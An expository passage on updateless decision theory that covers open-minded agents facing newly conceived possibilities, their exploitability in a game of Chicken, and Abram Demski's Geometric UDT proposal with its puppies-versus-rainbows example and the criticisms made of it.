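Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice's opponent can predict her perfectly. If her policy is never to swerve, an ordinary opponent foresees this and swerves, and Alice loses nothing. Then she sees her opponent keep going, and thinks for the first time of opponents who never swerve, whatever they predict. Her payoff is −10 for a crash and −1 for swerving. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy regardless, while an open-minded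 Alice swerves if she thinks her original prior should have given such opponents more than a 10 per cent chance.

An opponent can exploit an agent's open-mindedness. An ordinary opponent who knows how she thinks can keep going on purpose, so that the new possibility occurs to her and she swerves, losing 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best under its revised prior. They prefer to accept the exploitation.

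The case is similar when an agent gains enough computing resources to run a program it had excluded, except that it could have written down the program's code all along. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its revised prior. For programs, the agent could use Solomonoff's weights.

They also think an open-minded agent would choose to become closed-minded only if at least one of three conditions holds. Staying open-minded may take more computation. The agent may expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it does not endorse now. Or others may treat a closed-minded agent differently, for instance because its policy is easier to simulate, which makes its threats more credible. More computing power removes only the first motive. An agent with a hard cutoff also has the second, because it gives every excluded program zero probability and so does not endorse the beliefs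 it would hold after readmitting one.

In the discussion under *open minded updatelessness*, a commenter objects that future updates need no special treatment, since an agent can only expect its updated beliefs to match its prior on average. The reply is that open-minded agents need not violate the version of this principle that applies to growing awareness. But the principle doesn't settle whether Alice should use her old prior or the revised one once a new possibility has occurred to her.

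Abram Demski, who had defended open-minded UDT in 2024, published a concrete proposal, *Geometric UDT*, in November 2025. In his example, a machine does not know whether its makers value puppies or rainbows and gives each an even chance, but it will soon be able to find out. Whichever they value, they also value it in the world where the other answer is true. Puppies are worth 90 per world and rainbows 100. Always making rainbows has an expected value of 100, compared with 95 for making whichever the evidence favours. UDT therefore makes rainbows even after the machine has learned that its makers wanted puppies.

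Demski treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent falls back on the policy an ordinary updating agent would choose. If they can, it picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback. Always making rainbows would leave the puppy hypothesis worse off than the fallback, so the negotiation rules it out. Demski believes the same method applies to uncertainty about which prior is correct.

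One commenter answered that always making rainbows is right on these assumptions, because it has the higher expected value and the makers don't mind which world they are in. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe if the makers actually valued puppies. He wants a guarantee that holds whichever hypothesis is true, rather than the best average over both.

The underlying objection is that open-minded agents give up consistency to learn. An agent that revises its prior will not carry out the policy its earlier self judged best, so the earlier self has a motive to remove the ability to revise. Defenders answer that the earlier judgement should prevail only if the original prior was good, and that an agent that starts with a very broad prior may act on an absurd hypothesis in it for ever. Some critics of UDT go further, arguing that consistency is a poor standard for an agent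 whose prior is badly wrong, since the agent may never discover the mistake. Others think that no general rule can separate safe revisions from unsafe ones, so designers have to study each prior and environment.

Demski's method also has a technical weakness that matters for broad sets of hypotheses. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values, any policy that helps one hurts the other, so at least one of them does no better than under the fallback. The agent then has no reason to prefer a policy that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski notes that if every hypothesis has such an opposite, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. An agent that drew its hypotheses about value from all short programs would be close to this case, because reversing the sign of a program's output takes only a few extra bits.
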